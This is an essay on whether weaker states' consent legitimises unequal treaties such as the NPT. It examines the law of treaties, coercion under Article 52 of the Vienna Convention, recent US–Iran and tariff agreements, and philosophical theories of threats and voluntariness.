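# Whether smaller states' consent to unequal treaties makes the inequality legitimate

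## The argument from consent and the terms it uses

An unequal treaty is an agreement between states that places much heavier obligations on the weaker side. Historians use the phrase mostly for the nineteenth-century treaties that stronger powers imposed on China, Japan, Siam and others. Some modern treaties are unequal by design. A two-tier treaty gives one named or defined group of parties rights, exemptions or decision powers that the other parties lack. The standard example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which all but five of the parties renounce nuclear weapons. Several proposed agreements on advanced AI would divide states in a similar way.

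According to the argument from consent, an unequal treaty is legitimate towards the states it disadvantages because they agreed to it. Defenders of such treaties often answer complaints about the inequality this way, noting that the disadvantaged states ratified. Critics reply that the smaller states had no real choice, or that even a free agreement could not justify such unequal terms.

### How a state becomes bound

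State consent is a state's formal acceptance of a treaty. The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention entered into force only in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, so strictly it does not govern the NPT. This matters little in practice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* notes, lawyers generally take the convention to reflect customary international law (rules that bind states through general and accepted practice).

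Signing a treaty that requires ratification does not yet bind a state to it. Signature settles the text and expresses the state's willingness to continue toward ratification, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The state binds itself by ratifying the treaty, usually by depositing a formal document with the government or body that keeps the treaty's records. The interval gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass any laws it needs. If the treaty allows it, a state that never signed can join in one step, by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

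A state joining a treaty may sometimes attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision for that state. The reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, so a state could hardly join the NPT while reserving a right to build nuclear weapons.

Once a treaty is in force for a state, the rule of *pacta sunt servanda* requires that state to keep it in good faith. States outside the treaty have no obligations under it unless they agree to them. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can deny that it was ever bound only on certain grounds, such as fraud, the bribing of its negotiator or the unlawful use of force, and unfair terms are not among them.

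The international lawyer Matthew Craven, in *The Ends of Consent*, writes that jurists of the late eighteenth century stopped judging treaties by any standard of fair exchange. One of them, Georg Friedrich von Martens, reasoned that every nation must look after its own interests and that nobody has the authority to decide how much injury justifies setting a treaty aside. He listed five conditions for a binding treaty: the parties have the power to consent, they have consented, they have done so freely, the consent is mutual, and performance is possible. A lopsided treaty can meet all five conditions, which Craven finds, in one form or another, in the Vienna Convention.

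### The NPT's two classes

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date takes in the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. No state can qualify later, whatever it builds, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The articles that matter most here, from the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), come to this:

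- Article I: nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help non-nuclear-weapon states get them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, meaning IAEA verification, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.
- Article IV: all parties keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and undertake to facilitate exchange of equipment and know-how.
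- Article VI: all parties undertake to pursue good-faith negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.
- Article VIII: an amendment needs a majority of all parties, and that majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors.
- Article X: a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests.

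Short accounts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tend to present Article VI as a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), for example, describes those states as committed to pursuing disarmament. The article itself covers every party, and on its face it commits each one only to pursue negotiations.

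These articles contain two kinds of inequality, and a treaty can have either without the other. One is inequality of obligation, which means that some parties may do what others may not. Articles I to III create it. A non-nuclear-weapon state that builds a warhead breaks the treaty, but none of these articles forbids a nuclear-weapon state from building more. Only non-nuclear-weapon states have a duty to accept inspections under Article III.

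Inequality of control means that some parties decide for all. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention, every party may take part in deciding on and negotiating an amendment. Article VIII of the NPT departs from that rule by giving some parties a veto. The United Nations counts 191 parties, so an amendment could win 190 votes and still fail if the missing vote belonged to one of the five nuclear-weapon states. These states cannot use Article VIII to impose new duties on an unwilling state, because an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. They hold their veto permanently, while any other party on the IAEA Board has one only for as long as it sits there.

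The UN Security Council is closer to a pure case of unequal control. The Charter's ban on the use of force applies equally to all UN members, but the Council can make decisions that bind them all, and only its five permanent members can veto those decisions.

### Four things consent might do

People who say that a state "consented" may have different results of that consent in mind, which an everyday case helps to separate. A lodger rents a room from a landlady who can evict her at a day's notice, for any reason or none. The lodger read the agreement and had other rooms to choose from when she signed it.

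Her signature might make the agreement valid, so that a court would enforce it. It might also create a moral obligation: having given her word, she would be wrong to keep the room without paying. Neither would settle whether the terms are fair. If the man across the landing rents an identical room for half as much, she may owe the money and still have a reasonable complaint.

The landlady also has power over the lodger. Even if the landlady is kind and has never evicted anyone, the lodger watches what she says at breakfast, because only the landlady's goodwill keeps her housed. She is dominated, meaning that she is subject to another's power to interfere at will and has no control over how that power is used, even if it never is. Lovett (2009), in *Domination and Distributive Justice*, roughly defines domination as the arbitrary power that some people or groups hold over others who depend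 on them. Philosophers usually start from the master and the slave, but most agree that domination comes in degrees, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so the lodger can count as dominated without being anything like a slave. A proper notice period and a right of appeal would reduce the landlady's power even if the rent stayed the same, whereas halving the rent would not.

A treaty is valid if it exists in law and binds its parties. It is legitimate if the arrangement it creates is morally justified to those subject to it. A treaty can be valid without being legitimate. Political scientists sometimes use "legitimacy" descriptively, to mean how far states accept and comply with a rule. In that sense, the number of states in the NPT would largely settle whether its inequality is legitimate. The argument from consent is about legitimacy in the moral sense.

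The NPT Review Conference of 2026 shows that a treaty can remain valid while its parties accuse each other of violating it. The delegates met for four weeks and, for the third conference in a row, failed to agree on an outcome document. The American delegate called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator", and the Iranian delegate said the United States, Britain and France were manifestly violating their obligations by refusing to eliminate their arsenals. None of this by itself affected the treaty's validity, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, reminded reporters afterwards that its legal commitments remain.

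Validity alone does not create a moral obligation either. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who drafted early reports for what became the Vienna Convention, thought that even the legal force of consent had to come from something other than consent. He held that consent is only a method by which obligations arise, and that "it is not consent that makes consent binding" (quoted in Craven). Similarly, to argue that a state morally ought to comply because it ratified, a defender needs a further principle, presumably that promises ought to be kept. To conclude from this that the state has no complaint, the defender needs still more principles, which are easy to leave unstated.

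### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument from consent runs as follows.

1. The smaller states agreed freely.
2. Their governments had the authority to agree on behalf of their peoples.
3. Free agreement justifies unequal terms.
4. Free agreement also ends domination: a state is not dominated by a power that it has freely accepted.
5. A state that stays in a treaty while free to leave renews its agreement.

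The conclusion is that the treaty was, and still is, legitimate towards the states it disadvantages. This is a claim about each of those states, so the argument may succeed for some and fail for others.

If a premise fails, the treaty loses one defence but may have others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a general objection to consent theories, which is that if a body of law helps to prevent war, it is unclear why its authority over a state should depend on that state's agreement. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz bases authority on service instead. He holds that an authority is legitimate over people who would act better on the reasons that already apply to them if they followed its directives than if they did not. A defender of the NPT could drop the argument from consent and argue along these lines, but would then need evidence about who benefits.

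Much of the argument depends on what "freely" means in premise 1. Craven finds three notions of consent in the law of treaties. Consent can mean an exercise of free will, without coercion. It can mean a freedom that the law defines, so that only unlawful pressure counts against it. Or it can be purely procedural, so that a state consents by signing and ratifying in due form. On the procedural reading, premise 1 is true of practically every party to every treaty, but premise 3 then implies that a formality is a moral justification. The more demanding the reading of "freely", the more plausible premise 3 becomes and the harder premise 1 is to establish. A defender has to use the same reading in both premises. If premise 1 fails on that reading, the treaty may still be valid, since the law voids agreements only on narrow grounds, but the defender can no longer answer the state's complaint by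 pointing to its signature.

The argument needs premise 2 because states agree to treaties only through their officials. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for the state by virtue of the office, and a breach of domestic rules on treaty-making invalidates consent only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. The law does not require that the government be elected. If premise 2 fails, the state is still legally bound, but its people keep whatever complaint they had, because nobody entitled to waive it has done so.

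If those two premises hold and premise 3 fails, the smaller states gave their word with authority and may well owe performance. Like the lodger, though, they can object to the terms while keeping to them. They have a claim to have the treaty revised, but that claim does not by itself permit them to break it.

Premise 4 concerns the power some parties hold over others. If it fails, better terms will not repair it, because a treaty with generous compensation for the smaller states could still leave them dependent on the goodwill of the larger ones. The remedies would have to address control: who can amend the treaty, who judges compliance, and whether the larger states answer to anyone for their actions.

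Premise 5 extends the argument from the time states joined the NPT to the present. Most of the officials who took their countries into the treaty have long since left office, and without some form of renewal, their agreement has to justify the treaty to people who had no part in it. Article X supports the premise by allowing states to withdraw, which not every treaty does. States generally understand the UN Charter to allow no unilateral withdrawal, so remaining a member is no sign of continued agreement. If premise 5 holds, it might even make up for a failure of premise 1, since a state that joined under pressure could become a willing member later. If it fails, the argument depends entirely on each state's original decision to join and the conditions under which it made that decision.

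## Treaties obtained by force: what the law makes void

Premise 1 of the argument from consent is that the smaller states agreed freely. A defender of an unequal treaty can point out that it passes international law's test for when force invalidates a state's consent. That test, now in Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, is less than a century old and covers far less than most people would call coercion.

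### Why coerced treaties used to bind

Before the First World War, a state that signed a treaty with an enemy army on its soil was bound by it as by any other treaty. *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Rasmussen 2025) sets out a practical reason given by the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui. If a state could not count on its enemy to keep a peace agreement, it would have no reason to negotiate, and each side could find safety only in destroying the other. So the losing side also needed coerced treaties to be binding, because it could then cede a province to avoid losing more.

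Hugo Grotius, writing more than a century before Burlamaqui, had more doubts about such treaties. He thought that a ruler who had extorted something in an unjust war could not in good conscience keep it or hold the other side to its word. But he treated this as a moral defect, not a legal one. He presumed that any war declared and waged by a legitimate sovereign was lawful, and that the treaty ending it was too. Grotius therefore accepted that a treaty could be valid even if the stronger party did wrong to insist on it.

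Under these rules Austria, Prussia and Russia absorbed the whole of Poland-Lithuania. This shocked contemporaries, but according to Rasmussen they did not question its legality. The nineteenth-century treaties that European powers obtained from China under threat of invasion were lawful under the same rules.

All of this depended on war being a lawful way to settle disputes. States renounced war in the Paris Pact of 1928, which sixty-two countries eventually ratified. Once a state may not attack its neighbour, it is hard to see why it should keep what the neighbour signed away to avoid an attack.

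Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931 and set up a puppet state there. The United States announced that it would not recognise any change in legal rights made in breach of the Pact, a position now called the Stimson Doctrine. In March 1932 the Assembly of the League of Nations declared that its members had a duty not to recognise any "situation, treaty or agreement" produced by such means. Japan stayed in Manchuria, but the Assembly's declaration was the first by a body speaking for states in general that linked the ban on force to the validity of treaties.

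The Munich Agreement of September 1938 damaged Burlamaqui's argument. Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany, with British and French approval, but the concession did not make it safe, and within six months Germany had taken Bohemia and Moravia as well. Rasmussen draws a second lesson from Munich. If such agreements bind, a strong state can turn military advantage into legal title without a war. In 1945 the UN Charter prohibited the threat or use of force between states, with narrow exceptions, and in 1969 Article 52 of the Vienna Convention declared treaties obtained by such force void.

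### What Article 52 requires

Article 52 makes a treaty void if its conclusion was "procured by the threat or use of force" in violation of the Charter's principles. Most of the argument is about how to interpret those words.

"Force" means armed force, whether threatened or used. A threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. Having powerful weapons and being willing to use them is not automatically a threat. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a policy of deterrence might breach the UN Charter's ban on threats but need not. So a non-nuclear-weapon state cannot invalidate its consent to the NPT merely by pointing to the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states.

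To void a treaty, the force must also violate the Charter, which allows necessary and proportionate self-defence and any force that the Security Council authorises. A state that repels an invasion can therefore impose a valid treaty on the invader. Article 75 supports this by preserving treaty obligations that fall on an aggressor as a result of lawful measures against its aggression. But a victim that goes beyond lawful self-defence risks losing the terms it wins, as Rasmussen notes.

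A defeated aggressor is no freer when it signs a treaty than a defeated victim, since both sign to avoid more war. Yet the law upholds the aggressor's signature and voids the victim's. Article 52 therefore depends on whether the pressure was unlawful more than on how free the state was. In *Bombs for Bargains*, the Tehran law professor Heybatollah Najandimanesh bases the article on the maxim that a wrongful act cannot create rights, and treats the protection of consent as only part of its purpose.

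Rasmussen argues that the Security Council can also make a coerced treaty valid by endorsing it afterwards. An obvious example is the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, in which Ukraine made concessions to Russia after Russian forces had seized Crimea and parts of the Donbas. Other lawyers deny that anyone can validate a treaty that was void from the start. Even in Rasmussen's view, the Council could not validate a treaty whose terms break certain fundamental rules, such as the bans on genocide and forcible annexation. If the Council does have this power, the five states that can veto its use are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so states have unequal control over part of the law that protects weaker states' consent.

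Force does not void a treaty that the parties would have made anyway, but lawyers disagree about how close the link between the force and the treaty must be. Rasmussen requires a more direct link than that the treaty would not have been made without the force. In Rasmussen's example, State X invades State Y over a border region, the war reaches a stalemate, and both armies go home. Much later the two states settle the boundary, and X gets some of what it wanted. There would have been no settlement without the invasion, but Rasmussen would probably uphold it if nobody was threatening to resume the war when the talks began. Najandimanesh asks instead whether force had a "decisive influence" on the state's acceptance, even if the state had other motives too. Under either test, a treaty would be void if one state attacked another unlawfully and demanded the treaty's terms as a condition for stopping.

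"Void" means that a coerced treaty never had legal force. In most countries' contract law, by contrast, a victim of duress may choose whether to cancel the contract. Gerald Fitzmaurice and his successor as drafter, Humphrey Waldock, wanted the same rule for treaties, but the International Law Commission, the UN body responsible for the draft, sided with their predecessor Hersch Lauterpacht and made coerced treaties void from the beginning. None of the treaty's clauses can be kept, even the good ones. According to Najandimanesh, the coerced state cannot make the treaty valid by going along with it later, either, and the parties would have to make a new one under lawful conditions. If so, premise 5 could not repair premise 1 in these cases, at least in law.

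Governments sometimes honor agreements that their own lawyers consider void. In 1981 the US Department of Justice advised that the agreements that freed the American hostages in Iran were probably void because of coercion, but President Reagan complied with them anyway.

It is also unclear who decides whether a treaty was obtained by force. The Vienna Convention sends such disputes to a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations, and the state accused of coercion could decline to proceed. Rasmussen suggests a compromise in which other states may immediately refuse to recognise a suspect treaty, but are obliged to do so only after an authoritative ruling.

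### Threats against the negotiator

Article 51 deals with a different wrong, the coercion of a state's representative "through acts or threats directed against him". Lawyers accepted this ground long before they accepted the idea behind Article 52. The commentary *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State* gives the traditional explanation, which is that a state only appears to consent when its negotiator signs to save himself.

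In March 1939, Hitler and his ministers confronted Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, at a night meeting. The French ambassador reported that the German ministers chased Hácha and his foreign minister around the table holding the documents and pushed pens into their hands. Hitler also threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed, and Bohemia and Moravia became a German protectorate. Today the threats against Hácha himself would fall under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and the threat against Prague under Article 52.

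Before 1945 only the threats against Hácha himself would have counted, so earlier lawyers stretched the category of coercion against officials. They included the partitions of Poland because foreign troops had surrounded the assembly that ratified the treaties. Writers have treated the 1905 treaty that made Korea a Japanese protectorate in the same way, because the Japanese surrounded the chamber where the emperor and his ministers were meeting. The old distinction between coercing officials and coercing a state is hard to defend morally, since it gave more weight to threats to a few officials than to threats to everyone they governed.

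### Economic and political pressure

A smaller state is more likely to face a loss of trade, aid or diplomatic support than an invasion. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, delegates from the Soviet bloc and the Global South wanted "force" in Article 52 to include economic and political pressure. Most industrialised democracies opposed this. As a compromise, Article 52 kept its narrow wording and the conference condemned other kinds of pressure in a separate, non-binding text.

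The *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, adopted by the United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, "solemnly condemns" the use of "pressure in any form, whether military, political, or economic" to coerce a state into a treaty. The condemnation covers pressure that violates sovereign equality and freedom of consent, but the declaration has no test for when pressure does so and does not make any treaty void.

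Some lawyers still think that Article 52 could cover more. Del Negro (2017), in *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state*, argues that the article's drafting undermined the concept of consent and helped to entrench power politics. He sees some room to interpret it more widely, so that economic and political pressure would be illegal where it amounts to "true coercion". The moral case for this is fairly strong. A government that signs because its people will otherwise go hungry agrees no more freely than one that signs under naval bombardment, and the declaration can be read as conceding this.

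The drafting history, though, weakens the wider view as a reading of existing law, since the states that proposed it did not get it into the article. The wider view would also be hard to apply. The Charter already has a rule on when armed force is unlawful, but states may often withhold trade or aid for any reason they like, so a court would first have to decide which economic pressure was wrongful. Najandimanesh adds that states routinely bargain under economic pressure. Voidness could also harm a poor country that had signed under pressure but had since come to depend on the treaty, because it would lose the treaty entirely. The wider reading would be workable only with a milder remedy, such as a right to renegotiate.

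Even pressure backed by warships can be hard to prove. In 1961 Britain and West Germany accepted Iceland's twelve-mile fishing limit, and Iceland agreed that disputes about any further extension could go to the ICJ. When Iceland later announced a fifty-mile limit, both countries sued. Iceland refused to appear but told the Court that it had made the 1961 agreement while the Royal Navy was using force to oppose the twelve-mile limit. In its Fisheries Jurisdiction judgments of February 1973, the Court affirmed that a treaty concluded under the threat or use of force is void, but rejected Iceland's plea for lack of evidence.

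Judge Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico dissented. He wrote that a big power can put pressure on a small nation merely by insisting on its view, and that the presence of the Royal Navy in the disputed waters could be enough even if it never fired. He thought some moral and political pressures are real even though no document can prove them. This would be a difficult basis for a legal rule, because a court that accepted unprovable pressure as grounds could void almost any treaty between unequal states. But he was right that a failure to prove coercion does not show that a state agreed freely, which is what a defender of premise 1 needs to show.

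### The record since 1945

Rasmussen also checked how peace treaties have fared since the Charter, using fifty-five agreements from forty-one conflicts between states. The latest agreement is from 2023. An authoritative body such as the ICJ or the Security Council had found the use of force unlawful in twenty-two cases, and Rasmussen judged it plausibly unlawful in another twenty-four.

Control of territory changed hands in thirty-eight cases, but legal title passed in only twenty-four. Of those twenty-four, twelve left the boundary to a commission or later adjudication, five were settlements of the Second World War, and four gave territory to newly independent states. In the other three, one existing state transferred territory to another under the peace agreement itself. Including transfers by adjudication, Rasmussen found only three cases in which a victim had even arguably lost title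 to an aggressor.

Military and political commitments follow a similar pattern. Twenty-four treaties contained them, and they arguably favoured the apparent aggressor in only four: the Moscow Protocol, which the Soviet Union forced on Czechoslovakia after invading it in 1968; a 2002 agreement between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo; and the two Minsk agreements.

Rasmussen concludes that states have overwhelmingly respected the ban on coerced treaties. The counts are consistent with that conclusion, but also with the possibility that states could often keep what they had taken without a treaty, since in fourteen cases territory changed hands without any transfer of title. Wars of conquest have become rarer for several reasons, and Rasmussen does not claim that the study shows cause and effect. No international body has ever invalidated any of the fifty-five agreements under Article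 52, and no party has formally asked one to. The Moscow Protocol is among the clearest cases of a coerced treaty, yet the Soviet Union repudiated it only under Gorbachev, some two decades later.

Scholars also disagree about what Article 52 does to a peace treaty that transfers land. Rasmussen reads it as invalidating treaties that transfer territory from a victim to an aggressor. Nacar (2026), in *Could VCLT 52 Block a Peace Treaty Entailing Territory Transfer*, argues that the article concerns a treaty's form and not its content, so a territorial transfer after a war is not void in itself. The wording favours Nacar, since Article 52 does not mention what a treaty may contain. The terms can still be evidence of coercion, because few states give land to an invader for nothing. But if they matter only as evidence, Article 52 gives no ground for objecting to a treaty just because its terms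 are unequal.

### The United States and Iran in 2026

A possible treaty between the United States and Iran shows how hard these tests are to apply. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large military operation against Iran. A ceasefire and an American naval blockade followed. Najandimanesh, whose account of the war is sympathetic to Iran, writes that US officials warned of attacks on refineries, bridges and power plants if Iran refused their conditions. Asked what he would do without a deal, President Trump reportedly said he would bomb Iran the next day.

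There would be little doubt that force was used. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of a state's ports, so the blockade is more than economic pressure. Whether the force was lawful would be more contested, because a sound claim of self-defence would take the treaty outside Article 52. The Security Council could not settle that question against an American veto. On causation, Najandimanesh treats remarks like Trump's as evidence that the attacks were used to obtain terms, but does not say in advance that any agreement would be void.

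On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the one agreement the two sides did reach, a memorandum that gave them sixty days to negotiate a final deal. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell oil immediately. Price, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* that the memorandum appeared to give Iran several benefits up front while requiring little in return. A treaty procured by force is void even if its terms are good, but good terms make it more plausible that Iran signed for the benefits. If a final treaty on similar lines were void, Iran would lose the sanctions relief along with its obligations.

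No final treaty followed. The United States bombed Iran on 7 and 8 July, citing Iranian attacks on commercial ships, and again for thirteen nights from 11 July, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026). On 8 July Trump said the memorandum "is over". The sixty days ran out on 17 August without the planned peace talks taking place, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026).

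Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) reported that in mid-November the blockade was still in place and Iran was refusing to yield to it. VietNamNet's *Mỹ tuyên bố các đề xuất đàm phán của Iran* reported that on 20 November Trump criticised Iran's proposals and warned that he was ready to attack again, while Iran's foreign minister said that the memorandum was no longer on the table. So there is no treaty for Article 52 to void. Iran's refusals also show that a state under attack may still have a choice, even if refusing brings it great harm, and Article 52 does not require that the state have no choice.

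### Agreements signed under tariff threats

The pressure behind recent trade agreements is closer to what most smaller states face. On 2 April 2025 the United States announced "reciprocal" tariffs on many countries. Nesadurai (2026), a political economist, describes the tariffs as a stick that brought trading partners to the negotiating table. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia each signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and received substantially lower rates. By June 2026 the United States had signed nine such agreements, according to *Reciprocal in Name Only* (Appleton, 2026).

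Appleton counts about 200 uses of "Indonesia shall" in the Indonesian agreement and nine of "United States shall". This is a crude measure, since one duty can outweigh fifty others, but the gap is very large. Control is also unequal. RSIS (2025) reports that the United States may terminate the Malaysian agreement if Malaysia makes an agreement with a third country that "jeopardises essential US interests". Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) adds that the agreements affect who can still challenge trade measures and seek legal remedies.

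None of this makes the agreements void on the usual reading of Article 52. Lawyers read the article narrowly, as Institude's *From Multilateralism to Power Politics* observes, and these agreements work without military force. A tariff might break a World Trade Organization commitment without being a use of force. The 1969 declaration fits the case much better, but a government can use it only to protest. Governments can look for political ways out instead. In March 2026 Malaysia's trade minister told reporters that his country's agreement was "null and void". His ministry said he had misspoken, and he later repeated the claim.

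The United States did not attack Ukraine, but it linked its help in securing peace to a minerals agreement between the two countries while Russia was waging an unlawful war there. A commentary at Just Security discusses whether exploiting a third state's invasion in this way could count as procuring a treaty by force. Najandimanesh accepts that the coercion may come from a state outside the treaty. The claim looks weak on Rasmussen's stricter test of causation, because Russia was not fighting to get Ukraine to sign an agreement with Washington, but it is at least arguable on the looser test.

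### An ordinary two-tier treaty

Article 52 offers little basis for challenging a treaty like the NPT. Neither unequal obligations nor a veto over amendments triggers it. A state invoking it would have to show that it joined because it had been unlawfully attacked or threatened. Under Article 69 of the Vienna Convention, when one state's consent to a multilateral treaty is invalid, the consequences apply between that state and the other parties. The coerced state would be released, and the treaty would continue for everyone else. Article 52 would matter most for a two-tier treaty whose sponsors threatened to strike any state that stayed outside.

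So under the law's definition of free agreement, premise 1 is true of almost every party to almost every two-tier treaty. But premise 3 then means that unequal terms are justified whenever nobody used unlawful armed force to obtain them, so a state that signed to avoid economic ruin would have no complaint. The delegates who adopted Article 52 did not believe that, since they condemned economic coercion in the declaration even though they left the resulting treaties valid. The law of treaties has no stricter definition of free agreement that a defender could use instead.

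## Threats, offers and the lack of an acceptable alternative

A government that signs a treaty because a supplier would otherwise cut off its medicines has legally consented, since nobody used armed force. Whether it agreed freely is a hard moral question because almost every bargain puts some pressure on both sides. Philosophers have mostly studied this question using examples of robbers, employers and patients, but premise 1 of the argument from consent depends on the answer.

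### Hobbes's frightened prince and Hume's sleeping passenger

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes held that a promise made from fear is binding unless some law forbids keeping it. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom must pay it, because he received his life in return. Likewise, a weaker prince who makes "a disadvantageous peace" with a stronger one must keep it. Hobbes thought that people who give in to a threat are still choosing what they take to be good for them. Only a new and just cause of fear, arising after the promise, can excuse the prince from keeping it.

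Hobbes allowed some exceptions. A man who promises money to a thief is bound to pay only until the civil law releases him. In Hobbes's day no such law stood above princes, but Article 52 of the Vienna Convention now releases a state from a treaty that another state obtained by unlawful force, so a modern Hobbesian might release the prince from his treaty. Hobbes also thought that nobody can give up the right to resist a violent attack. This exception would probably not help a state that renounced nuclear weapons, since it can still defend itself by other means.

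But the prince's duty to keep the peace does not make the terms of that peace fair. Hobbes's second law of nature holds that people should give up their right to all things when others do too, and keep only as much liberty as they would allow others. A two-tier treaty does not meet that standard, even if it is binding. So a defender of such a treaty can use Hobbes to argue that the smaller states should comply, but not that they have no complaint.

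In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued against the view that anyone who stays in a country consents to its government. He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is really free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who would drown if he left and so does not consent to the master's authority by staying. Hume still called consent the best foundation a government could have, but he thought it had very seldom existed.

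Unlike a state that ratifies a treaty, Hume's passenger never promised anything, so the example applies most directly to premise 5, the claim that staying in a treaty renews a state's agreement. To apply it to premise 1, suppose the ship's master tells the passenger to sign a contract or go overboard. The passenger is then in much the same position as Hobbes's prisoner. Hobbes would hold him to his signature, but Hume's reasoning suggests that signing is no better evidence of free consent than staying on board. Hume also doesn't say who carried the man onto the ship, and it seems to matter whether the master did.

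### Nozick's baselines

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick holds roughly that one party coerces another if it tries to keep the other from doing something, credibly says that it will make doing it less attractive, and succeeds at least partly because the other wants to avoid that consequence. In the case of a treaty, the coercing state would be trying to keep the other from staying out.

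Ordinary bargains have much the same structure. A robber will hurt a woman unless she hands over her purse, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless she pays for it. Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing what happens if she refuses with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise be in. The robber makes a threat because people can normally keep their purses without getting hurt, while the travel agent makes an offer because people do not normally get free holidays.

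Nozick described the baseline for telling threats from offers as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what would happen or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes one morning to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. Compared with what the slave expects, this is an offer. But the owner has no right to beat him, so compared with what ought to happen, it is a threat. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave surely prefers not being beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

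If the baseline is only what the other party expects, a party that has mistreated another for long enough could describe a pause in the mistreatment as an offer. This baseline can also make ordinary business count as a threat. The university handout *Coercion* (2026) gives Harry Frankfurt's counterexample of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a less attractive offer.

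The main objection to Nozick's solution is that the recipient's preferences seem to be the wrong test. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences count when the two baselines differ, they should also count when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by this reasoning, an electric company would be coercing customers if it cut them off for not paying their bills, because they would prefer free electricity.

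### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is the usual starting point for later work, relied mainly on a moral baseline. He thought a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and leaves the other party no reasonable choice but to give in. A proposal is wrongful if the proposer will make the other party worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating its rights.

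Both tests are necessary because a wrongful threat can be trivial. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener describes someone who threatens to break a person's windows unless she consents to something. The threat is wrongful, but it may not invalidate her consent, since she could refuse and demand compensation for the glass. Whether someone has a reasonable choice also depends on what is demanded. A threatened beating can leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though the same person could reasonably refuse to commit murder.

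A common objection is that rightful threats can coerce too. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is surely coercing the gunman, even if she is entitled to shoot. Similarly, the Security Council might lawfully threaten sanctions against a state that refuses inspections, and it would be odd to say that the state then let the inspectors in freely. Wertheimer's defenders can reply that the state has no complaint about how the Council obtained its agreement. That may be true, but the reason is that the sanctions were justified, and the state's agreement adds little to that justification.

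The other objection does more damage to the argument from consent. David Zimmerman raised it about work under capitalism in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). People who argue over whether employers coerce workers usually think the answer will help show whether the system is just. But if they judge coercion against a moral baseline, they must settle what workers are owed before they can tell whether anyone is coercing them. A defender of an unequal treaty who adopts Wertheimer's tests has the same problem. Much of the appeal of citing a state's signature is that doing so seems to require no theory of what states owe each other, but nobody can apply the test of wrongfulness without one.

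A threat may be coercive even if the threatened act is normally allowed. Kiener notes that some philosophers count it as coercion to threaten to report a crime to the police unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. On this view, the wrong lies in the link between the threat and the demand. This matters for treaties because a large state often threatens only to stop doing something it had no duty to do.

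### Choosing because nothing else is acceptable

In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. What is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being, so merely disliking an option does not make it unacceptable. On this view, voluntariness depends on the chooser's options rather than the conduct of whoever made the proposal, so a famine can make a choice involuntary even if nobody threatened anyone.

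The word "because" in this definition makes voluntariness depend on a state's reasons for joining, not just its options. Suppose two states would both face ruin outside a treaty. One joined for the sake of regional peace and would have done so even with good alternatives. The other joined only to avoid ruin. Only the first acted voluntarily, although both had the same options and signed the same text.

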